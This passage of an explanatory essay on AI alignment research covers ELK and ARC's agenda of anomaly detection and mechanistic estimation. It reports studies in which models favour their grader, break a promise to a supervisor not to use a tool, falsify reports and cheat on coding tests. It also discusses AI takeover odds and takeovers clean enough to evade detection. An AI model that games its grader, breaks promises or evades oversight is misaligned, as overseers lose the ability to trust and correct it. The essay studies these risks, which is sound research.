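They also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe, which is roughly what a vault owner would have. Only one method, a probe trained on easy comparisons between numbers, scored above 0.75 (0.5 again means guessing). It scored 0.87 on a large model but 0.67 on a smaller one. No method was reliable on all the tests.

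Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct answers. In a real application the failure could go unnoticed, since someone who needs an unsupervised method usually has no answers to check it against. Experiments with known answers are therefore much better at ruling methods out than at certifying them. It would be reckless to trust a method in the vault if it follows a character's opinion when the sum is easy to check. Users of a method that passes still have to assume that questions nobody can answer resemble the ones it was tested on.

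### Models that follow the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test what a model is tracking without needing to know the answer to a hard question. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader (here, an automated process) scores a model's outputs and training reinforces those that score well. A model could learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it expects the grader to reward. Nobody can distinguish the two by watching the model as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

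The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, including memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Let $p_1$ be how often the first copy uses the style it believes the grader rewards, and $p_2$ how often the second copy uses that same style, which it believes leadership prefers. The measurement is

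$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

Each term is the log odds that a copy uses the style, and a positive result means the model favors the grader's taste. The test needs a second party because a model that learned only the grader's taste might treat users as sharing it. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no descriptions of AI behavior to imitate.

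The team applied this to four stages of a single OpenAI o3 training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model favored the grader more at later stages, in conflicts with users as well as with leadership. The changes were much smaller in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear in some evaluations and mixed in others.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

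| Share of promises broken | Early stage of training | Late stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late model broke its promise before it saw any documents, but the fall to 9% suggests that its honesty had come to depend largely on whether it expected to benefit from being honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. In a separate experiment, an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests favoured the grader's style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

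A reward-seeking model and the human simulator both match the intended system wherever the evaluator is right, so more training data from those cases can't remove either of them. If the vault's owners rewarded answers that seemed true to them, a reward-seeking model that understood this would tell them what they already believed, just as the human simulator does.

But the human simulator is a procedure for answering questions and needn't have a goal. It works out what a person would conclude and reports that, regardless of what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change, and may become more honest, as the late version of o3 did. A reward-seeker also needn't model a person, since its grader could be a set of automated tests. o3 was choosing its own actions, whereas ARC's reporter is a separate component that reads another model's activations.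 An honest reporter attached to o3 could in principle reveal that o3 was about to break its promise.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model track its evaluator, at least in this one run, but only indirect evidence about what a reporter would learn. Its method may be more useful for ELK. Researchers could teach one copy of a reporter that understands text that people can spot a certain camera trick, and teach another copy that they can't. The two copies should then describe some scenes differently if the reporter is a human simulator, but give the same answers if it is a direct translator. A difference would reveal a human simulator even if nobody knew what had happened in the vault.

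Agreement between the copies would be much harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean the documents failed to change the relevant belief. The method also requires the concepts in the documents to match the model's own. They thought a match likely for "the user" and "the grader", which are useful for any capable model to represent, but noted that heavy reinforcement learning might push a model towards concepts that ordinary documents can't describe. If a reporter's concept of "what people can spot" took such a form, the documents might not affect it, and a simulator could pass the test.

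## What the Alignment Research Center assumes instead (2022–2026)

By the time the first of these experiments appeared in 2023, ARC had largely stopped trying to train reporters. In its 2021 report, ARC was especially excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, and over the next year this became the focus of almost all its research. Christiano described the resulting plan in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), a post about joint work with Xu. ARC would explain why a predictor normally forecasts a safe-looking diamond, then flag any new case in which that explanation fails.

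### The normal reason for a safe-looking diamond

The vault's owners start with scenes in which the diamond looks safe and really is. In a forecast of such a scene, millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, the views from several cameras match, and the picture hardly changes from one frame to the next. Something in the predictor's weights must produce this extremely specific pattern, and ARC wants an algorithm that identifies it. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for a new plan, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast. If it doesn't, the owners reject the plan.

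Suppose the explanation is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light the same way. An atom-for-atom replica would also fail the check. Diamonds normally keep their shape because small disturbances can't dislodge their atoms. Here, a huge disturbance happened to leave an atom in every old position. Christiano suggested that if the diamond still looked safe for the normal reason, one could define whatever the robber had done as not stealing it.

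People choose something they can already recognise, the picture on the screen, and the algorithm traces it back through whatever the predictor computes, so nobody has to find a "diamond" variable. One predictor's model might be built from objects that last by default. Another might simulate light and atoms, so that a lasting diamond is a complicated consequence of its physics. The two explanations would look nothing alike, but the owners would use them in the same way without needing to understand either. ARC's counterexample to imitative generalization, a world model with no recognisable diamond in it, is therefore much weaker here.

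The plan needs a definition of "explanation", which didn't yet exist. ARC hoped to formalise the rough arguments that mathematicians make when they treat quantities as independent until they know of a connection. When Filan interviewed Xu in July 2023, they discussed using such a formalism to define a "mechanistic anomaly" mathematically.

### When good reasons are rare

A diamond can look safe for several reasons, and a few cases of tampering may slip into the training scenes. Christiano's proposal allows for this without anyone having to say which reasons are bad. Let $p_k$ be how often reason $k$ makes the diamond look safe in training, and choose a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the share that could be due to bad reasons. A set of reasons $S$ is "plausibly good" if

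$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \geq (1-\varepsilon) \sum_k p_k.$$

The algorithm flags a new scene if it finds a plausibly good set that does not explain why the diamond looks safe.

| Invented example: why the diamond looks safe in training | Some robberies | Almost no robberies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.94% |
| The vault stops a robber | 9.99% | 0.05% |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.01% | 0.01% |

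If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, a plausibly good set has to cover 99.9% of the cases. With the training scenes in the middle column, a plausibly good set can leave out tampering but not successful defences, so the algorithm flags new cases of tampering and passes new successful defences. With the scenes in the right-hand column, a plausibly good set can leave out successful defences too, so the algorithm flags a vault that cleverly stops a robber as well as a hacked camera.

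Christiano considered this the more serious kind of false alarm, because the owners want an AI that can protect the diamond in new ways. His tentative remedy was to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. The algorithm would have to explain each sensor's reading in the new scene while explaining as little as possible of why the two agree. If the vault has stopped a robber, both readings depend on the diamond being there, which is also why the sensors agree in the training scenes, so the explanation can't account for the readings without accounting for the agreement. If a robber has faked both readings, the explanation can account for each one separately and leave the agreement unexplained.

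The plan depends on what counts as part of an explanation. Christiano wanted choosing a set of reasons to be like picking terms from a sum. If the algorithm could divide the explanation in any way, it could always find a set of reasons that left out the new scene. The plan assumes that explanations can be divided into parts in a suitable way, though it doesn't assume that the predictor stores concepts readably.

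### No outrageous coincidences

ARC's reason for thinking there is an explanation to take apart comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimal digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find some explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

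Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, turns part of this idea into an exact conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of $3n$ bits into a different string of $3n$ bits. Say that a circuit has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs with that ending. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing such an output, so the chance of avoiding it every time would be about

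$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, this probability is roughly $10^{-445}$. Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit, since zeros at the end of the input become ones. The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking algorithm that takes a circuit and a short "advice" string and meets two conditions. For every circuit with property $P$, some advice string makes the algorithm accept, and for 99% of random circuits, no advice string does. If so, every circuit with this unlikely property has a structure that someone could point out briefly.

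A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would. ARC finds this surprising and thinks there is a structural reason for it. Neyman wrote that a full explanation of a network probably can't rely on "convenient assumptions, like features being linearly represented". The explanation also doesn't need to make sense to a person, because ARC wants to give it to an algorithm.

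Critics of the general principle point out that many patterns in mathematics hold for a long time and then stop. ARC's version allows for some luck, and calls for an explanation only when a coincidence is much too unlikely for the length of its description. Hilton explained that 10 bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen without any special reason. Neyman reported that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, the circuits with property $P$ had very obvious structure. This is mildly encouraging, but small circuits are the most likely to have simple explanations.

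### Estimating without trusting samples

During 2025 ARC adopted a more practical test of whether it had explained something. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers how to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes is infeasible when they are very rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$, and estimating that directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the results.

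The matching sampling principle generalises this hope. For any type of network, there should be an estimator $G$ that does at least as well as sampling when it has a suitable explanation $\pi$, which can be about as long as the list of weights $\theta$. Write $M_\theta(c, x)$ for the network's output on a random input $x$ in a context $c$. With the computing time needed to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, $G$ should satisfy

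$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error from taking $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The context prevents $\pi$ from simply containing the answer, because no short explanation can list the answers for a huge number of contexts.

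ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term it hasn't formally defined. As a working rule, the estimator must never assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an overview by the physicist Michael Winer, illustrates this with prime factors. Each number gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1. The task is to estimate the average score over a long range of numbers. Winer's range goes up to about a billion, but 100 is enough to show the method.

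Of the numbers from 1 to 20, 8 score +1 and 12 score −1, for a total of −4. Someone who treated these 20 as typical would estimate the average over all 100 numbers as −4/20, or −0.20. The mechanistic estimator has no information linking these 20 to the other 80, so it counts the other 80 as zero and gives −4/100, or −0.04. The true average is −0.02, because 49 of the 100 numbers score +1 and 51 score −1.

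The mechanistic estimator could also be badly wrong. If every number up to 100 had scored +1, treating the first 20 as typical would have given exactly the right answer, while the mechanistic estimate would have been 0.2. ARC replies that such a pattern would have a reason, and that the estimator would do well if given that reason as advice. The matching sampling principle therefore relies on something like the no-coincidence principle.

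Refusing to generalise from samples makes more sense for a trained model, which may have learned to behave well on exactly the kinds of input that people test, than it does in arithmetic, where nobody is trying to fool anyone and the refusal looks perverse. Winer made the same distinction when discussing real data. ARC is willing to use samples to learn how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, because nobody has optimised the world to mislead ARC, but not to learn what the chatbot will do.

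### Watching the weights form

Even if every network has an explanation, finding it could be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble any program as thoroughly as ARC's obfuscated human simulator of 2022. If a trained network were that scrambled, no one could find its explanation by studying its weights.

ARC proposes running an explaining algorithm alongside gradient descent. The algorithm would record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, before anything could scramble it. ARC conjectures that this needn't take much more computation than the training itself. If it took the same amount, the total would double, which Neyman called a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. That is still far more than ARC had hoped to use for training reporters, which was about a tenth of the computation needed to train the predictor.

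The record would include facts as well as methods. If a model learned chemistry that no human knows and relied on it in its plans, the estimator's advice would include the same chemistry. Winer thought that extracting all such facts from the finished weights would be completely infeasible.

Nobody knows what form this advice should take. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce the network, but only by repeating the training. Useful advice may be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. Winer admitted that this part of the agenda contained many half-baked thoughts, that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

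Ordinary training doesn't reward scrambling a network, but ARC plans for it because it wants to later train the model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe. If the estimator missed some dangers, that training would favour models with those dangers. Watching from the start of training is a sensible precaution against that. It wouldn't obviously help with knowledge a model picks up after training, such as the notes on the internet that Alfour had worried about.

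### Results on networks that have learned nothing

ARC's clearest successes involve random networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method for estimating the average output of a simple type of network without running it. The method takes statistics of the inputs, such as their means and correlations, and computes the corresponding statistics layer by layer. For wide networks with random weights, the estimates are more accurate than sampling. Hilton compared this result to the base case of a proof by induction and expected the inductive step, handling what training adds, to be much harder. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) solves related problems that also have no learned parameters.

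Even tiny trained networks have been hard to understand so far. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and a substantial effort to understand one with 432 had failed. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* described earlier experiments on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the model's internals were better than naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but more sophisticated sampling methods were better than both.

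### Christiano's two bets

In the second half of 2026 Christiano returned to lead ARC and gave his odds. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, put the chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. By "break down" he meant that nobody could use them to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He presented ARC's approach as the most promising single backup for that case, and said that its success rests mainly on two bets:

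- Every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano thought this very likely.
- Finding a good explanation of a network's behaviour is tractable, and not much harder than finding the behaviour was in the first place. He gave this less than even odds.

His argument for the second bet is historical. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated ones, so perhaps it could find the explanations too. The analogy is suggestive, but mathematicians choose what to work on and tend to publish what they understand, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss.

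Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Allowing for smaller benefits, he guessed that its work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. In 2021 he had given much better odds, an even chance, that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, but that estimate had no deadline and didn't require ARC to find the solution.

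The worst-case outlook remains. In the comments, Christiano said that other approaches rely on the assumption that generalization is sensitive to training details that developers can easily adjust. He wanted methods that would probably work even if capable models always learned to game their training.

### What became of the vault

Matching sampling is about how often something happens. It doesn't determine whether a diamond on the screen is real. Anomaly detection was meant to do that, but ARC has made little progress on it. Winer listed it as an optional ingredient and said it was mostly a low priority. Many colleagues were still optimistic, but nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, had written a post about its obstacles, which Hilton (2025) recommended in *Obstacles in ARC's research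 agenda*.

Christiano described the gap in replies to readers. The word "trying" will never appear in an estimator's output, he wrote, so nobody could use one to learn directly that a model is trying to take over. But people could use it to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and that chance should jump when an attempt begins. This fails if the AI takes over so cleanly that an investigation would find nothing. He said people would then have to do the philosophical work of referring to the causes of their observations, not just the observations.

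That is the vault problem again. ARC has set it aside while trying to understand the predictor, because Christiano thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck.

### Are the new premises safer?

The premise that explanations exist is weaker than a representation hypothesis in that it doesn't require a network to store human concepts in any particular way. An explanation can be as long as the network, can be written in a formal language that no person can follow, and need not include the concept of a diamond. But the premise is also much broader, since it covers every sufficiently surprising behaviour of any computation. Neither premise implies the other. People might find a readable direction for "the diamond is gone" in a network they otherwise couldn't explain, or have a complete explanation in which no human concept appears.

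The premise that explanations can be found with a feasible amount of compute is stronger than the premise that representations are readable. A vault owner who relies on readable representations needs to find a few facts, while ARC needs to find all the structure that training adds, using roughly as much compute as training did. Christiano put the chance of this below 50%, whereas Burns was 75–80% confident that powerful language models would represent truth much as current models represent related features. The two estimates concern different claims, but ARC evidently chose its premises because they would cover a model whose concepts nobody recognises, not because they were the most likely to hold.

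| Premise | How exact is it? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human concepts have simple encodings | Exact for a chosen concept, probe and set of scenes, but no agreed general statement | A failed probe, though it may have looked for the wrong concept |
| Very surprising behaviour has a short explanation | Exact for one property of reversible circuits | A proof that every efficient checker fails |
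| Mechanistic estimates can match sampling | Exact apart from the word "mechanistic" | A type of network for which no such estimator can exist |
| Explaining costs about as much as training | Nearly exact, with the same gap | Explanations whose cost grows faster than the cost of training |
| A failed explanation reveals tampering | No mathematical statement | Nothing definite yet |

The circuit conjecture is stated exactly, but it may be hard to settle. Neyman described it as a much weaker version of NP = coNP, the claim that whenever short proofs exist for one answer to a yes-or-no question, they exist for the other answer too. If NP equals coNP, ordinary short proofs could serve as the advice and the conjecture would hold, as long as property $P$ is as rare as it seems. Refuting the conjecture outright would therefore also prove that NP and coNP differ, which would settle one of the hardest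 questions in the field. Researchers could still undermine the conjecture by showing that it contradicts another widely accepted one. Neyman expected that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it, so it could stay open for a very long time. ARC has said that if someone refuted it, ARC would reconsider whether neural networks are explainable and perhaps change direction.

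ARC had also made a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimators can always beat sampling by a certain margin. With $m$ samples, the squared error shrinks like $1/m$, and the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots$ grows without limit. Roughly speaking, ARC conjectured that a good estimator's squared errors would shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reported several cases where this is true and a counterexample showing that it isn't true in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof in a collaboration with ARC. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators match sampling.

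The slogan "features are directions" never had a test of this kind. But particular claims about readability can be tested on the models people actually use. After Goodfire published its measurements of one language model's neurons, inneratom-ai repeated a version of them on 23 other models within weeks. ARC can't yet do anything comparable, because its estimators provide little information about any network that has learned something complicated.

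ARC's premise that its methods can scale as well as training does may be the first to fail in practice. Christiano said that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training, and that if the agenda is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That may be about all the time available. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.
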